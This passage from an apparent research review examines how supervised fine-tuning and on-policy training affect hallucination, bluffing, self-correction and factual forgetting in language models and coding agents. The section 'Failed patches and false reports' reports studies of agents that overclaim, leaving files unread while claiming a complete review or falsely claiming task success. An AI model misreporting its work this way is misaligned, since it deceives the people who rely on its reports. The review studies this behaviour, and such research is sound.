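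*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model retracts a planted error. The same false statement, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often when the error was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message.

Tsui attributes this gap to the fine-tuning data. In five common SFT datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words, although those examples are also much longer. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the gap by 76 percent, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 percent.

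This result supports covariate shift as the cause of the failure, but it weakens the case that only on-policy training can fix it, because a fixed supervised dataset was enough once it covered the missing situations. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning, not SFT, produced usable self-correction. Tsui's result suggests that the content of the SFT data matters at least as much as the training method.

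Models catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues found far higher rates, but they had chosen questions where a wrong answer would come with claims that are easy to check. A greater willingness to retract may therefore not help with most natural errors, because the model may not detect them.

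### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the snowballing one on the reasoning of two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They sampled 2,500 mathematics problems. When a final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the fault was factual, rewrote it as a standalone question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70 percent of the failures. For the version without thinking mode, errors on facts the model knew affected 22.8 percent of all problems, while missing knowledge explained only 3.8 percent. A different judge model gave similar figures.

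These errors do not necessarily follow from earlier mistakes. Adding irrelevant conditions to grade-school problems lowered the same model's accuracy from 89.7 to 75.1 percent, and the thinking version's from 94.8 to 81.5 percent. If a model answers a question correctly in isolation but not in context, something in the context interfered, but it may not have been an earlier mistake. The results are still compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues, who planted errors in earlier turns, because a thinking model can ignore those errors but has to condition on the reasoning it is currently writing.

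Hu and colleagues then trained the model with a version of GRPO that gives more credit to reasoning steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Failures on facts the model knew fell from 22.8 to 16.9 percent of problems, while failures from missing knowledge fell only from 3.8 to 3.2 percent. This is what we would expect if training a model on its own text makes it better at using its knowledge without adding to it. However, the comparison does not include ordinary GRPO, which accounted for most of the improvement on two of three hallucination benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, the score rose from 45.9 to 54.5 with ordinary GRPO and to 55.3 with the new version.

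Researchers also disagree about whether training for reasoning makes models hallucinate more overall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that it does, along with disagreement about models that go through a full sequence of training stages. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for matched comparisons and found none establishing that a specific change improved reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts.

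### An expert that finishes the student's attempt

Software agents take dozens of turns to fix a bug, which gives drift more room. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured it by comparing two student models with their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recorded attempts the students had learned to copy. They selected 10 software problems and collected 50 attempts from each model. An embedding model turned the full history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories had nearby vectors. For each turn, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to groups of student vectors and another to groups of expert vectors, then computed the Fréchet distance between them:

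$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_e \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_e - 2(\Sigma_s \Sigma_e)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_e$ are the average student and expert vectors, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_e$ describe how the vectors spread around those averages, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Groups of expert attempts stayed very close to each other, so random variation does not explain the rise. But each history includes everything that came before, so harmless differences in style also add up. The measurement therefore shows that the student ends up in different situations from the expert, but it does not show that the student handles them badly.

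Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, adapts DAgger. The student starts a task, and at a random point in the first 30 turns the expert takes over and finishes it, without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. The researchers keep only attempts whose final patch passes the tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part. Because the expert finishes the task instead of only labeling the student's turns, the researchers can check the result with tests, but the method loses DAgger's formal guarantee.

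The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that a correct patch must pass. Lauffer and colleagues report that success rates were higher than with ordinary imitation by a relative 14 percent for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13 percent for one with 32 billion. The larger student solved 34.4 percent of the issues after training on 2,000 expert demonstrations, and 39.0 percent after training on 961 demonstrations and 961 corrections. The 13 percent gain is 4.6 percentage points, or 23 more solved issues. With about 3,000 training examples in total, the same student solved 40.0 percent using the mix and 36.0 percent using demonstrations alone.

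If drift explains the gain, corrections should help more when the student has had longer to drift. Lauffer and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of corrections that began at turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30. The success rates were 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 percent, respectively. They rise in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight issues.

The 32-billion-parameter student's own text was useful as context to respond to, but training the student to imitate that text was harmful. When the student also trained on its own turns within the corrected attempts, its success rate dropped from 40.0 to 31.8 percent, barely above the 31.2 percent it started with. Training on its own complete, successful attempts left it below that starting rate.

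### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues followed the original algorithm more closely, choosing at random at every turn whether the student or the teacher acted. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher's probability of acting was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the rest. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a variant, the student acted first and the teacher finished, much as in expert corrections.

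The table gives the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 34 that failed to build.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

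The mixture beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for one student and 3.6 for the other. With 466 issues, each rate has a standard error of about two points, so neither lead would be convincing alone, but the result is more convincing because the mixture led for both students. GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it trained on only 293 tasks and these students rarely solved any.

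SFT was also at a disadvantage because its training set contained only the 684 teacher attempts that passed the tests. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing the methods at equal numbers of training samples. On a subset of 100 issues, SFT peaked at 20 percent and then slipped to 19, while the mixture continued to 26 percent. On-policy distillation was slower early on, at 13 percent when the mixture had reached 20, probably because a weak student's unaided attempts give the teacher little to comment on usefully. Contexts written entirely by the student were therefore not the best choice here.

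To measure drift, Li and colleagues let the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and computed its reverse KL divergence from the teacher on the text the student produced. DAgger's guarantee concerns a similar quantity, the learner's disagreement with the expert in situations the learner reaches. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under the mixture, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The later rise under SFT could come from drift or from overfitting to a small dataset. Measuring the divergence on the teacher's own text would help tell these apart, since overfitting should raise it there too.

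The two software studies make it likely that drift occurs in long agent tasks and that expert labels on histories partly written by the student reduce the harm it causes. The gains are moderate, at a few points each, and both studies use teachers stronger than their students, which is the case where interaction should help most in theory.

### Failed patches and false reports

Neither study measured honesty, but Li and colleagues recorded how often the 4B student submitted a patch, which allows a rough comparison. Subtracting the issues the student solved from those for which it submitted a patch leaves the issues for which its patch did not work.

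| Training of the 4B student | Submitted | Solved | Submitted but not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 11.2% | 40.9% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 11.6% | 41.8% |
| SFT | 97.6% | 22.9% | 74.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 98.5% | 23.4% | 75.1% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 97.9% | 27.3% | 70.6% |

The pattern resembles the 100-question example, although submitting a patch is not a claim that it works, and the benchmark doesn't reward an agent for giving up. Imitation taught the student to submit patches like its teacher far more reliably than to solve problems like its teacher. The mixture did only slightly better than SFT in this respect. Data selection encouraged the habit. SFT kept only successful attempts and the interactive methods discarded any attempt without a valid submission, so almost no training example showed an agent stopping because it could not solve the problem.

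The teacher's labels would not have supplied the missing caution, since they don't depend on what the student knows. Interactive labels are more promising for reports about the agent's own work. If the student never ran the tests, its history shows this, and a teacher reading the same history can write "I have not run the tests". The teacher then has no information that the student lacks, and its label depends on what the student did. This works only if the teacher reports honestly and the dataset keeps the failed attempts.

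Even recent models sometimes misreport the work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files that fit comfortably in their context. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 work reports from ordinary use and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Neither study identifies which stage of training is responsible.

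Agents seem less likely to claim false success when someone can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the result. A reasoning model had the highest overall rate, 79 percent.

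Task scores can fail to detect an agent's false claims of success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of the same delivery task in which a tool rejected the agent's first attempt. One agent acknowledged the failure, and the other claimed to have delivered the files. Both later completed the delivery by another route, and the automatic grader gave both full reward.

No study appears to have measured false claims of success before and after DAgger-style training. The nearest equivalent is a reinforcement learning study, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), which used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. In 20 separate GRPO runs, the model was then rewarded for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. Before GRPO, the model admitted 68 percent of its failures. Afterward the average was 63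 percent, but individual runs ranged from 26 to 90 percent, with ten above the starting point and ten below. The share of puzzles solved varied much less, from 34 to 49 percent. The trained models falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 percent of their failures. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the range was 2 to 59 percent.

These GRPO runs used only on-policy text, so on-policy training alone does not create or preserve honest reporting. One reason is that GRPO scores whole answers, so penalizing a failed answer also makes the honest sentence at its end less likely. In three pairs of runs, shielding that sentence from the penalty raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points, but larger follow-up experiments did not show that shielding reliably reduced variation between runs. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behavior on failed answers did reduce this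 variation, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved fewer puzzles.

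## Controlled experiments on supervised fine-tuning and factual errors

Drift can hardly explain errors on short factual questions, because the model has written almost nothing before it answers. Experiments with such questions therefore show the effect of the training answers themselves more clearly.

### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what a model already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions about real people, places and works, such as "Where was X born?", repeating each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

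| Category | Test | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is right with some of the prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | It is never right, but some random samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts it did not know, and tested it on facts that did not appear in training. A lower score therefore mostly means that the model now fails on facts it could recall before.

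The damage depended on how long training lasted. When accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had memorized the whole set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the lower the model's accuracy. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the early stopping point to 25.8 percent after 50 passes, and accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

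A simple regression summarizes the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $U$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. When the training set is half known and half unknown facts, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the drop in that run, from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. The harm extended to seven kinds of question absent from training, so learning where obscure places are located can make a model worse at naming a company's founder. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller on these questions, at −3.0.

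Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to generate answers that its knowledge does not support. Their accuracy figures cannot show this directly, because the models in the half-and-half comparison answered every test question both before and after accuracy dropped. Their answers got worse, but they did not become more willing to answer.

Another experiment is relevant to willingness to answer. The researchers replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know" and trained again. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

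| Label for unknown training facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At early stopping, the new labels reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7. Under the scoring rule from the 100-question example, which deducts $c$ points for a wrong answer, this raises the score whenever $c$ exceeds about 0.19. The whole procedure is supervised training on a fixed dataset. The researchers used the model's own samples only once, to decide which questions to relabel.

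### How a model answers unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the knowledge-mismatch argument more directly. They reasoned that when a model has no useful knowledge about a group of training examples, it can still reduce its training loss by learning one "blind guess" that fits the whole group as well as possible:

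$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

$L$ is the training loss and $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, either a written answer or a reward function. Under SFT, the best blind guess matches how often each answer appears in the unfamiliar examples, as in the 100-question example. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would make the same guess on new questions it knew nothing about.

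Two Llama 2 7B models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In one model's training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other's, half of those answers were B and half were C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

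The researchers then fine-tuned the model on trivia questions with three different sets of labels. When every training question was labeled with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", it increasingly abstained instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels but assigned them at random, and the model's behavior no longer varied with familiarity. A model therefore learns when to abstain only if the "I don't know" labels are on questions that are unfamiliar to it.

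Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, since a guess could do no worse, but they increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. Scoring abstention at 0 corresponds to $c = 1.5$, so a model should answer only if it is more than 60 percent sure.

These experiments are good evidence for the behavioral side of the argument, because Kang and colleagues changed only how they labeled or scored the examples and observed the effect on questions the model could not answer. The results also count against giving on-policy training a special role, since SFT and reinforcement learning could each produce either habit. But the models were small, and each was trained for a single narrow task.

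Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage for long answers. Someone writing a suitable demonstration biography would have to leave out exactly the facts the model hasn't learned, whereas a grader only has to score what the model wrote. But a learned reward model can have the same weakness as the model it grades. If its training data contain true claims that it can't verify, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

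Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by Llama 2 itself, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, and another on text from GPT-3.5. Both used labels from FActScore, a tool that splits a text into separate claims and checks them against retrieved evidence. The language model trained with the reward model based on Llama 2's own text wrote about as many true claims as the other language model, but far fewer false ones.

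### Losing facts the model knew

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to the loss of existing knowledge, which they call factual forgetting. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

The training set contained 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and the main test used other highly known facts. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, test accuracy rose to 93 percent in the first pass or two through the training set, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Without any unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96 percent. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower when the training set included unknown facts.

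Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **The behavioral account.** This is Schulman's argument that SFT teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues take it to predict similar damage from any unknown facts, whatever the names in them look like.
- **The capacity account.** The model has limited room for facts, and new ones displace old ones. Damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect stored facts broadly.
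- **The interference account.** New facts disturb the internal representations of similar stored facts. Damage should then depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

To separate these accounts, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had name-like labels that recombined parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training settings were the same for both, and the model learned all of the new facts in either case. With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points when the new places had name-like labels. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

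The researchers also created intermediate labels by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with fragments of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind of label resembled those of real cities.

| Label of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Drop after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
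| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In the runs with a million facts, replacing the real countries used as answers with invented or random ones hardly affected the drop, which stayed at 38 to 41 points for name-like labels and about 4 for identifiers. Conditions with the same number of facts gave the model equal reason to answer without knowledge and equally many facts to store. Kaplan and colleagues therefore conclude that interference explains the results, and that the behavioral and capacity accounts do not.

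### The associative-memory formula

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that links subjects to answers. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$, called its key. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. The memory $W$ adds up all the stored pairs, and the score for answer $y$ to a question about $x$ is $s_y(x)$:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top} \qquad\qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

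Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the memory by

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\, k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For a question about a stored subject $x_h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

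$$\eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena. It also raises that score for Milan, in proportion to the similarity $\rho_{jh}$ between the two keys. The model forgets where Milan is once the score of some other country overtakes Italy's. Kaplan and colleagues approximate $p_h$, the chance of this after $M$ new facts, as

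$$p_h \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h \sqrt{d}}{\eta \sqrt{S_h}}\right), \qquad S_h = \rho_{1h}^2 + \rho_{2h}^2 + \dots + \rho_{Mh}^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their similarity to the stored one, and decrease with the model's confidence. In line with the last point, the smallest model's accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 21 points on "maybe known" facts and 13 points on highly known facts.

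The formula explains the ordering in the table, but it has trouble comparing different numbers of facts. Random identifiers have an average similarity of 0.45. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so a million identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like labels can give at most 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. Taken literally, the formula predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the ten thousand names caused a drop of 10.3 points.

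Counting only the similarity beyond what all keys share might repair the formula. The invented places were spread evenly over the countries, so their effects along the shared part would largely cancel. The derivation assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which was not true in the experiments.

The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but some of the evidence for interference is that they move. The model's representations of known places shifted by about 11 percent after it learned 10,000 name-like places, compared with 5 percent after it learned random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account. The experimental evidence for a link between similarity and forgetting is stronger than the formula's explanation of it.

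### Forgetting and bluffing

The results rule out one version of the behavioral account, in which any training on unknown answers makes a model worse at recalling what it knows. But Schulman and Goldberg's version is about questions the model can't answer. In the 100-question example, the closest copy of the demonstrator still gets all 60 familiar questions right and makes its 27 errors on the unfamiliar ones. Their version predicts no forgetting, so finding another cause of forgetting does not contradict it.

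The design could not have detected bluffing, because Kaplan and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes confident, made-up answers about things the model never knew. Their additional tests cover facts the model knew less well, but these too measure accuracy, not how often the model admits ignorance.

Researchers could test the behavioral account by training the model on the random identifiers and then asking it about one that was not in the training set, with "I don't know" as a possible answer. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would name a country, even though it had forgotten almost nothing about real places.

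The same distinction applies to Gekhman and colleagues' study. The drop in accuracy they measured is evidence that learning new facts through SFT damages a model's knowledge of old ones. Their relabeling experiment and the work by Kang and colleagues are better evidence for the claim that SFT teaches bluffing.

The two problems may still share a mechanism. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model the birth years, death years, universities and fields of study of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When all the training facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model's attention weights on the person's name, which measure how much it draws on those tokens, fell along with accuracy. A model that doesn't use the name has to give much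 the same answer for everyone, which is what Kang and colleagues mean by a blind guess.

Even a few new facts did severe damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts late in training restored attention to names and much of the accuracy. Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spreads mainly between questions with similar wording. Similar wording alone can't be enough to spread it, though, because Kaplan and colleagues used identical wording for names and identifiers.

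### Self-distillation and frozen layers

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting without any on-policy text. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, then saved a copy as a fixed teacher. Training continued on the full dataset with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

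The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second is the forward KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of the training examples, so the student generates none of its own training text. Accuracy on known facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent under standard SFT.

Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. The best such method left accuracy at 83.4 percent, compared with 90.8 for self-distillation and 78.0 for standard SFT. In a separate test with 10,000 name-like places, penalizing changes in predictions for only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position held the drop to about 3 points, while using 76 random tokens left it at about 10.

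When a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, freezing part of the network can also limit forgetting. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, let the model learn the question format but only 1 percent of the new facts. Accuracy on known facts stayed at 93.1 percent. Training only the feed-forward layers, which other research links to the storage of facts, caused as much forgetting as training the whole network. Across all the parts tested, accuracy on known facts was lower the more new facts the model had learned.

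Both methods also helped in fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Standard SFT ended with accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest value reached in any run, while self-distillation ended 1.7 points below that value and training only the attention layers ended 0.9 points below it. The effect is less certain here because the test had only 229 questions. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, standard SFT lost 2.6 points, or about six questions.

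On-policy feedback is therefore not necessary for preserving what a model knows. But neither repair addresses bluffing. The self-distillation teacher had trained only on questions it could answer, so it had never been taught to abstain, and the penalty keeps the student close to the teacher. Freezing layers keeps the model from learning new facts but still lets it learn the format, which could include the habit of always answering.

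### Training on the model's own answers

A developer can also keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data by having the model write its own demonstrations. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. They compared text the model wrote unaided with text it wrote using retrieved documents. The second kind was more accurate but contained facts unfamiliar to the model. They used both kinds of text for SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO).

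| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved documents at test time | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own text | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own accurate text preferred to own inaccurate text | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, text written with retrieval preferred to own text | 12.7 | 34.9 |

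Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate, slightly under SFT and severely under DPO. SFT on the model's own text did not improve accuracy over the untrained model either. Accuracy improved only when training combined the model's own text with accuracy grades. That training used pairs sampled in advance, so it did not need new text from the model during training.

To test their full method, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on its own answers to prompts that call for facts and on human answers to the rest, then applied DPO with a separate score for factual accuracy. The share of correct claims in biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard SFT and DPO, and an automatic judge rated the two models about equally helpful. Because both the SFT and DPO stages changed, this gain can't be credited to the choice of demonstrations alone.

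*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the SFT stage alone on Qwen3 4B, using 3,468 prompts with human answers, and found no improvement. A model's own answers include guesses, and training on those answers teaches it to keep guessing. Using text from the model is therefore not enough unless something separates those guesses from the rest.

### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the model's knowledge

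Becker and colleagues instead kept the human answers and removed what the model didn't know. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. A stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on memory.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive one that contradicts it.
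4. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

About 79 percent of the claims that depended on memory survived. The next table shows the results for biographies of 500 people written by the trained models. It also includes a method that deletes claims that the base model assigns a low probability, and one that checks the base model's own text against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximations calculated from the published counts and percentages.

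| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Model's own answers, as in FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Human answers without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Model's own answers, checked and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite eliminated more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Its average FActScore was 76.4, compared with 34.1 for standard SFT, but these scores exaggerate the improvement because a refusal counts as a fully accurate answer. Without refusals, the averages are about 52 and 34. Part of the remaining gap arises because the model refuses to write about the people it has learned least about.

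In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues tested the cause more carefully by building three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers. The sets differed only in which memory-dependent claims remained in the ordinary answers.

| Known claims among those kept | Refusals on 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
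| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same 302 examples of refusing led to 214 refusals in one case and 4 in another. Demonstrations of abstaining apparently have little effect if the other demonstrations assert things the model doesn't know, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' result for randomly placed labels. Training was also about as harmful when half of these claims were unknown as when all were. The sets averaged from 12.6 to 16.5 claims per answer, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it is still the most direct evidence here that knowledge mismatch causes bluffing in long answers.

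The refusals were not very precise. On one set of questions, half of them unanswerable because they mentioned invented things, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model refused from 51 to 79 percent, but it also raised the share of answerable questions refused from about 24 to 47 percent. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

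Recall Rewrite shows that a developer can reduce bluffing without on-policy feedback. The base model's answers show which facts it has learned, but another model writes the final demonstrations, and the dataset stays fixed during training. The method has no way to correct the trained model when it becomes too cautious. A penalty on the trained model's own unnecessary refusals could do this.

Becker and colleagues also compared their approach, Recall Rewrite, with the developer's checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7 percent after SFT to 45.7 percent after DPO and 51.8 percent after reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model, reached 47.3 percent with 120 refusals. On a broader set of subjects, it reached 82.7 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the developer's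 final model. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better. Becker and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning would improve a model already trained on the rewritten answers.

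## Direct comparisons of on-policy and off-policy honesty training

To isolate the effect of training a model on its own text, an experiment has to change the source of the text while keeping the model, questions and scoring the same. Few studies do all of this. For example, TruthRL's comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT also changes the reward.

Researchers also use "on-policy" to mean different things. Some researchers sample answers from the model once, before training, and run ordinary SFT on this fixed set. Others sample from the current model at every step, and only this is on-policy in the strict sense.

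### The model's own text and Wikipedia's

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared SFT on Wikipedia text with SFT on answers that the model had written once, before training. The texts were biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2. Because the length of an answer affects its accuracy, they split each text into claims and kept the number of claims per training example the same across sources.

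They also filtered the model's own claims in two ways. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other kept claims that a probe of the model's activations rated as true. The table shows the share of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
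| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own text, claims that the probe rates as true | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The most informative comparison is between training on Wikipedia text and training on the model's own claims that Wikipedia supports. Both datasets consist almost entirely of true claims, but the model could already produce its own claims. Training on these gave the higher score for every model in all three subject areas, as the knowledge-mismatch argument predicts. Length does not explain the difference for Mistral, since its two trained versions wrote 10 and 11 claims per biography. They also abstained at similar rates, in 27 and 28 percent of cases.

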